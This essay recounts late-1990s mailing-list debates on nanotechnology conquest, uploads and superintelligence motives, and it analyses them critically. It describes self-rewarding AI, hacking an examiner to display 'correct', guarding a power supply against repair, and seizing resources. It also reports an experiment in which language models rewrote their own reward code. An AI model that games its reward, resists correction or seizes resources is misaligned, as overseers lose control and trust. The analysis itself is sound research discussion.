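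Damien Sullivan doubted that any lead would last. He suggested that the trailing laboratories, with more combined brainpower than the leader, could work together and catch up, perhaps just by publishing their results as scientists usually do. Bostrom answered that the leader could find partners too, and would be more attractive to join. The reply is fair, but a leader that shares its work with enough partners is no longer a single power taking everything. Laboratories that expect the leader to eliminate them also have a strong reason to join each other.

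Carl Feynman, who had been on the AI panel at EXTRO 3, doubted that anyone would develop nanotechnology quickly. He estimated that the simplest self-copying device would contain about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car. After years of work, Drexler and Merkle had designed some bearings, a transmission and a few other parts, and he calculated that a complete machine would take about a thousand years at that rate. Bostrom thought a crude device would be much easier to design than an efficient one. But Feynman agreed entirely with Bostrom that if superintelligence came first, the design work would be almost instantaneous.

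Feynman also asked what a conqueror would gain. He argued that nanotechnology reduces the resources needed for everything, not just conquest, and that anyone who wants raw materials can go to the asteroid belt. Bostrom replied that the conqueror would gain half the universe and remove an enemy that might attack later.

On September 3, in *Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) proposed a "near consensus" on four points. If research continued, somebody would eventually develop nanotechnology. An immune system against goo would have to be global. Without one, life on Earth would soon die out if everybody could make their own nanotechnological machines. A power with no ethical motives would gain more than it lost by eliminating its competitors, if it could.

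The replies showed no such consensus. Sullivan began with "Nope" and doubted that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was even possible. In Bishop's tally of the answers, Curt Adams objected that something would eventually beat any immune system, so a single global one would mean total defeat. Feynman "utterly" disagreed about eliminating competitors. Finney agreed with Bostrom on this point. He reasoned that trade is normally more profitable than slavery because slaves work badly, but that a nanotechnological conqueror could turn whatever it captured into an extension of itself.

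Bostrom protested that he had said only what would be rational without ethics, though he also thought the first power was rather likely to eliminate its rivals. Peter McCluskey made a better objection, that a power can't be sure it is able to eliminate its rivals because it doesn't know what defences they have hidden, and a failed first strike would leave it with a furious enemy. He concluded that only an omniscient power should feel confident about striking first. Bostrom's proviso makes his claim plausible but limits it to a situation that no real government could be certain it was in.

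Finney's main objection was ethical. He thought most people would refuse to kill millions whose only crime was that they might compete one day, and he expected the first laboratories to work on defences instead. Two days later he compared the situation to the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Attacking the Soviet Union might have spared the world the Cold War, but the United States would then have found the next attack easier and might have become a terrible tyranny. Similarly, a power that exterminated everyone else might come to fear its own parts, make itself rigid and uniform for safety, and end as a nearly mindless plague spreading through the universe. Finney admitted that the argument was fuzzy.

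Bostrom replied that the dominant power could include everybody willing to cooperate, which he hoped would be most of the world. The rest, "some rogue states and possibly China", would have to join or give up their weapons, but nobody had to exterminate them. If the result lacked diversity, the coalition could create some later. This brings Bostrom much closer to Finney's position, since a coalition of most of the world is very different from one laboratory that destroys its rivals. His answer on diversity is weaker, because Finney valued independent competitors partly for preparing a power for surprises, and rivals that it designs and controls are less likely to surprise it.

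### Copies and wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had already described an abrupt change that did not require conquest. He supposed that AI would turn out to be very hard, and that people would learn to model small parts of the brain long before they understood the whole. They could then move a mind into a computer, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how the software works.

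A contract lawyer who has become an upload might accept somebody's offer to pay for a copy of her if she thought the copy would find life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own computer and repay it out of wages. Uploads who think this way keep making copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the lowest that any of them will accept, and much of the profession may then consist of copies of the upload who accepts it. The copies need no childhood or training, so their number can grow as fast as factories build computers for them and investors lend the money.

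Total wealth still rises. Hanson gave no figures, but this follows from a standard economic model in which output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is the number of workers. If copying multiplies L by 1,000 and K stays the same, output rises 100-fold and the wage falls to a tenth. Owners of capital still receive a third of the output, so their income also rises 100-fold.

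People who own a reasonable share of capital therefore get richer, while people who live on wages alone lose nine tenths of their income. Hanson advised readers to diversify their savings, and governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He admitted that politicians often miss deals that could help everyone. His argument shows that everyone could gain, but whether they would depends on how assets are distributed.

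He thought a delay would make the change more sudden, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Once copying began, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. His scenario, like a spike, has a small number of founders, but their advantage comes from the labour market.

### Whether a copy is the same person

Hanson could leave open whether an upload is still the person whose brain it came from. The list argued about this in September, in a thread called "Does a copy know?". A Dutch subscriber, den Otter, argued that it is not. If the scan leaves the original brain intact, there are two people, and neither will be reassured if someone offers to shoot one of them on the grounds that the other will survive. Destroying the brain during the scan only kills the original sooner, and the copy is still a new person. The copy will sincerely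 believe that he is the original and never died, but his belief doesn't help the original.

Clark argued that a person is a process. In March, Clark (1997) asked whether people are more like bricks or symphonies. If two synchronised record players are playing the same symphony and somebody smashes one, the music doesn't stop. In *Does a copy know?*, Clark (1997) wrote "I am not a noun, I am an adjective", meaning that he was the way matter behaves when it is organised in a John Clark way. He argued that the particular atoms can't matter, because one hydrogen atom is the same as another and the body replaces its atoms all the time.

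Clark also argued against the idea that location distinguishes a person from an exact copy. He imagined himself and his copy standing at equal distances from the centre of a symmetrical room while a mad scientist claims to swap their brains instantly. Neither man notices anything and no instrument detects a change, so Clark concluded that nothing had happened. If a perfect copy was still not him, he wrote, the difference would have to be a soul, and he thought the soul was "hogwash".

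Yudkowsky added a case in which an original program and its identical copy run in step. Someone gradually swaps parts between them until the original consists of copied code and the copy consists of original code. He asked which one is you at the end, and which is you halfway through. People who think identity depends on the original material have no obvious answer.

Clark's arguments are strong against anyone who thinks the atoms matter. They are weaker against den Otter's case, because two things can be exactly alike and still be separate. Clark's symmetrical room contains two brains, and showing that swapping them makes no difference doesn't show that destroying one makes no difference. In a post that Smith quoted, Clark admitted that he would be frightened and angry if he faced a gun and knew his double didn't, but said that by then the two would no longer be exact copies. Any original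 who wakes up after a scan has also started to differ from the copy, so destroying him then is a loss even on Clark's view.

Den Otter's view is hard to defend when a scan destroys the brain while its owner is unconscious. If a frozen person can survive a long interruption and wake in the same brain, den Otter needs to explain why waking in an identical brain would be death. He considered it important that thinking had ended with the original brain, but freezing also stops thinking.

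Geoff Smith, who began on den Otter's side, mostly agreed with Clark by September 21. But Smith's first thought was that a copy would be a threat, and he asked whether Clark would want one. Hanson's economy needs only a few people who wouldn't mind being copied. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who regard losing a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Those uploads would make the most copies of themselves, so Clark's view could become common even if den Otter was right.

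## What an artificial mind would want

An upload would start with the desires of the person it came from, while a designed mind would have whatever desires its designers gave it, on purpose or by accident. Bostrom raised the subject on January 28, seven months before the argument about goo.

### A machine that can reward itself

In *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) imagined a superintelligence that understands its own construction as well as a future neuroscientist might understand a brain, and that can change any part of itself by rewriting its program or rewiring its circuits with a robot arm. He called such a system autopotent. He thought superintelligences might well tend to be autopotent, because self-knowledge would come easily to them, and people might give them the power to change themselves or they might get it by cunning.

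Suppose the owners of an autopotent system want it to solve a hard physics problem and make it feel pleasure when it succeeds. If pleasure is all it ultimately wants, solving the problem is only a way of getting pleasure, and the system has a quicker one. It can switch the pleasure on directly, at full strength and for as long as it likes. It can even put itself into exactly the state it would have reached by solving the problem.

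Bostrom's remedy was to change what the system ultimately wants. If it wants the solution itself, neither pleasure nor a false belief that it has found the solution would achieve its goal. The system would know this in advance, so it would have no reason to produce either. He concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist".

"Stable" seems the wrong word. Once the system has switched its pleasure on, it has no reason to switch it off and might never do so. It would be useless to its owners but might not be harmless, since if it wants its pleasure to last, it has a reason to guard its power supply and stop anyone from repairing it.

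On February 3 Hanson (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, suggested another solution, which he credited to Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. The system could want to do what people say, and also want to go on wanting this. Bostrom replied the next day that he had meant something similar. His post had allowed pleasure a part in the scheme if the system also thought it bad to tamper with its own motives. But he had called that an external value, which was misleading, because it concerns what happens inside the system. To clear this up, Bostrom sorted goals into four kinds:

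| | State | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | Pleasure; believing a theorem | Pleasure that comes from a virtuous act; believing a theorem as a result of checking it |
| **External** | Complexity in the world | Complexity in the world that evolved naturally, without human intervention |

The shortcut of rewiring itself lets a system satisfy only goals about its internal states. A system can give itself a belief in a theorem, but rewiring can't make it true that the belief came from checking the proof. Solving the physics problem could mean several kinds of goal. A correct answer on paper is an external state, and working out the answer for itself is a sequence of internal states. If the goal is only to believe it has the answer, the system can satisfy it by rewiring itself.

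Hanson's second want may not need to be built in. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent with a goal for the future usually has a reason to keep that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still wants it later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a formal result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016), who found that self-modification is harmless if the agent judges possible futures by its current goal, and dangerous if the agent is a hedonist. "Harmless" here means that the goal survives, and an agent would protect a bad goal too.

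### Goals and evidence

A system observes the outside world only through cameras, instruments and records, and an autopotent system could probably tamper with all of them. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of solving the physics problem by honest work, and a 99 per cent chance of breaking into the examiner's computer and making it display "correct". If it ranks plans by their chance of producing a real solution, honest work scores 0.10 and the break-in scores 0. If it ranks them by their chance of producing the display, honest work still scores 0.10 but the break-in scores 0.99.

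Bostrom's argument holds for a system that ranks plans by what they would actually achieve rather than by how successful they would appear. Human behavior suggests that such a system is possible. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them falsely believe their sick child had recovered, even though they too can judge the child's health only from evidence. But Bostrom assumed that designers could choose which kind of system they were building. Someone who trains a machine by rewarding it whenever a display reads "correct" encourages both ways of ranking plans equally, and may not find out which one the machine learned until it has a chance to cheat.

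*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which they had not been trained to do. They did this less than 1 per cent of the time, and further training reduced but did not eliminate the behaviour. As in the 1997 case, the models pursued the reward directly instead of doing the task. But the training was artificial, and the models were far from autopotent.

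A machine that aims at a real result has no reason to fool itself about it, but may never be certain it has achieved it. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to keep counting them. Each count is worth less than the one before, but the machine will continue, and acquire more resources to do so, as long as nothing else serves its goal better.

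### People with nothing to lose

In the first reply to Bostrom's January post, Max M Rasmussen, who signed himself Max M, changed the subject to human motives, which he thought were the most dangerous thing about the technologies the list admired. He argued that exponential growth would give extremists weapons of mass destruction even without AI, and that one madman with a recipe for goo could destroy the world. He also feared that if a technical elite held all the power, a great many unhappy people would be willing to use such weapons.

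Sandberg agreed about the danger but thought that changing people's goals was probably much harder than developing nanotechnology or AI. He thought education could reduce the number of dangerous people but never to zero, and that somebody might destroy the world by forgetting to tell a self-copying machine when to stop. He found fault with halting technology, watching everyone, and building an immune system against goo. The option he had left was dispersion, which presumably meant that people should spread out so far that no single disaster could reach them all.

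A simple calculation supports them. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, and ten million people have one, the chance that somebody uses one is about 63 per cent.

Bostrom had also considered human motives, and ended his post by arguing that the long-term future depends mainly on the limits of physics and on higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke has one. Bostrom thought that once drugs or other technologies let people rewrite their ordinary desires, the higher-order desires of the most powerful agents would decide whatever physics left open. Max M replied that the least powerful also matter if destruction becomes easy.

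### Whether there is a purpose to discover

Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could discover the right goal. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He gave his reasons two weeks later, on December 3. In his example, a person crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow his nose, and blows his nose to stop an itch. Each goal gets its justification from the next, and the chain ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there for no good reason. The real Meaning of Life would be a goal that justified itself. He expected it to be the same for every mind, much as a first cause of the universe would not depend on who observed it.

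He hadn't found this goal, so he thought people should meanwhile create minds that could. He thought a superintelligence that questioned all its goals would reach the same conclusion and therefore be ethical. He warned against giving it anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because built-in rules might backfire. He believed that human lives had objective meaning, but if they turned out not to, he didn't care, ethically speaking, "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

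The argument has a gap near the start, because a chain of reasons might never end, or might end somewhere different for each mind. In February Yudkowsky put the chance of engineering an objective, self-justifying goal at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on how optimistic he felt that day.

Yudkowsky's main opponent was Eric Watt Forste, another subscriber. Yudkowsky had asked whether 74 degrees was the Meaning of Life for a thermostat, since a thermostat also acts to bring something about. Forste answered that only intelligent beings can pursue many of the things worth pursuing, and that Yudkowsky had simply asserted that value is independent of anyone who values things. Yudkowsky replied that an enormous table of stored responses could pursue any goal that a mind could, without being a mind. He didn't think pleasure was the answer either. If it were, he argued, the logical course would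 be to turn the universe into artificial pleasure centres, which people feel deep down is "a dead end". This would be Bostrom's self-rewarding machine extended to the whole universe.

The lookup table is a good reply to Forste because it shows that being hard to pursue isn't what makes a goal valuable. But it doesn't support Yudkowsky's own view that value exists independently of everybody, because an account of value can be incomplete even if that view is false.

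They returned to the subject on September 9, after Yudkowsky wrote in the uploading thread that without an objective Meaning of Life nobody knew whether death was a bad thing. Forste offered a friend's definition of it: "You're soaking in it." Yudkowsky refused to restart the argument, but told newer members that his version was experimentally testable and Forste's wasn't, "so there". Forste replied that he had never claimed meaning was subjective and would probably need a few more decades to decide. He objected to the idea that people have an ethical duty to build machines to discover the meaning of life for them, and thought there was much more to life than an AI project.

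Forste had the stronger argument. Testing Yudkowsky's view presumably means building a superintelligence to see what it concludes, which could be fatal if he was wrong. Not knowing what is valuable is a reason to be careful with things that might turn out to be valuable, including people, rather than a reason to hurry.

In October, John K Clark objected that an objective definition of "good" would not give anyone a reason to do good, so there would be no reason to prefer one definition to another. Yudkowsky answered that he was looking for "the" objective definition, because only one was right. But he still needed to explain why a mind that knew the right definition would care about it, since he expected superintelligences to be ethical because they would discover what was right.

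### Simple values against complex ones

Bostrom took an agent's values as given, whether they came from a designer or an accident. In the August argument about goo, he imagined a superintelligence that wants to organise as much matter as possible into the arrangement it values most. Strategy and ethics aside, it wouldn't care whether the matter was untouched or already part of somebody else's computer. Forste asked how it would work out which arrangement was best. Bostrom replied that this might be easy or hard, depending on the values, but that a superintelligence with those values was more likely to bring them about than one without them. The superintelligence he imagined would therefore "junk" the other computers if it could.

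Forste suspected that any agent with values simple enough to turn into a blueprint would soon lose to agents with more complex values and less predictable behaviour. These agents would find it hard to calculate what was best, so they would hesitate to destroy a computer in case they made things worse. They could also rent the computer instead. Forste thought existing hardware was worth more in use than as atoms, and doubted that a superintelligence could escape the laws of economics.

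Forste's first claim confuses values with behaviour. Deep Blue had about the simplest aim possible, to win at chess, but its own programmers couldn't predict its moves. A single-minded agent may have an advantage, because it can put everything into winning. Forste was more convincing about hesitation, since destruction is hard to undo and an agent that isn't sure what it wants should keep its options open. Bishop made a similar point in September, arguing that a superintelligence would at least know that it couldn't foresee the consequences of destroying information. Neither argument applies to an agent that knows exactly what it wants and has no use for the information.

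The economic argument depends on how much an agent would gain from trade compared with seizure. Suppose renting a rival's computer brings in 2 units of value a year, and the same matter would bring in 10 if rebuilt. Seizing the computer is worthwhile unless the fight and the rebuilding use up more than the extra 8 units a year. Trade is safest between agents that can hurt each other or that are hard to replace.

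Sandberg suggested that a superintelligence might value nature and leave simple forms of life alone. Bostrom agreed that it might, but only if somebody had given it that value. He also expected sentimental values to fade. People keep a lock of a lost lover's hair partly for the feelings it brings back, and in future they could produce those feelings more efficiently by manipulating the brain.

This fits badly with his January post. Someone who keeps the hair because it was hers has a goal about an external sequence, which no change to the brain can satisfy. Bostrom did say, though, that only some sentimental values were really about feelings, and his argument covers only those.

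### With or without a guarantee

In the December 1997 draft of his paper on timing, Bostrom wrote that people would create superior machines if anyone could guarantee their "perpetual obedience" to humans. If nobody could, he wrote, "my guess is that they will be created anyway". In the published paper, he changed the guarantee to one that the machines will "never harm human beings" and replaced "my guess" with "probably".

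The published paper also describes the problem more exactly than the draft, which had said only that people disagreed about how to contain the danger. It says that whether programmers can arrange a superintelligence's motives to guarantee obedience, "or at least non-harmfulness", is contentious. Obedience would not guarantee harmlessness, because an obedient machine would help Max M's madman, whom a harmless one would refuse.

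In both versions he gave the same reasons for expecting people to go ahead. Every step towards superintelligence is profitable, armies want it, and there is no natural place to stop. Some people wouldn't mind if machines gradually replaced humans, and he thought the others might be unable to agree on a ban or enforce one. These are good reasons to expect strong pressure to continue, but they don't show that a ban must fail.

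### Building values in

In the July 1998 argument with Hanson, Clemmensen added that people might not even be able to understand what a superintelligence wanted. Hanson asked why he linked intelligence so closely to motives. Intelligence improves a creature's tactics, Hanson wrote, but "doesn't change one's primary purposes much at all". He proposed to predict future motives by asking which ones help their owners survive and spread, and which ones minds inherit from their ancestors. Both favour a desire to colonise space, and neither favours a desire to die. This method works well for uploads, but it is less useful for a machine written from scratch, which has no ancestors, or for a single power with no competitors, because selection requires competing alternatives.

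In December 1998, Bostrom (1998) proposed to Yudkowsky that people define a moral system that places great value on human survival, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He said a superintelligence would be clever enough to understand how they meant the system to apply. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked."

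Yudkowsky gave an example in which a rigid definition of "human" keeps people alive and screaming for billions of years, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom thought safeguards could make this unlikely, such as a clause that let humans and their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic vote. But the clause still needs a definition of who counts as a human descendant, and a superintelligence might be very good at persuading voters. His plan also has the same difficulty as the physics problem. A superintelligence could understand what people meant without wanting it, and his second step assumes that designers know how to make it want what they meant.

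Yudkowsky also objected that it would be morally wrong to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert. Bostrom wanted to get into the driver's seat before the truck picked up speed. Bostrom added that even on Yudkowsky's view, sparing humanity was a sensible insurance policy in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

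Yudkowsky gave up his position in stages. In March 1999 he said his AI design no longer depended on objective morality. By 2004 he was calling his belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. He traced the mistake to arguing against his parents and others who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He still thought they were wrong about humans, but he had drawn the wrong conclusion about machines.

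Bostrom's 2012 paper turned Hanson's remark into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows that objective moral facts may exist, and even that fully understanding them would move anyone to act on them, but a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without that understanding. He repeats his January 1997 warning against expecting superintelligences to have spiritual or scholarly tastes, and adds that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. Such a machine would have reasons to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might interfere. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so asking where a mind's motives come from, as Hanson did, still helps to predict which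 minds people will build.
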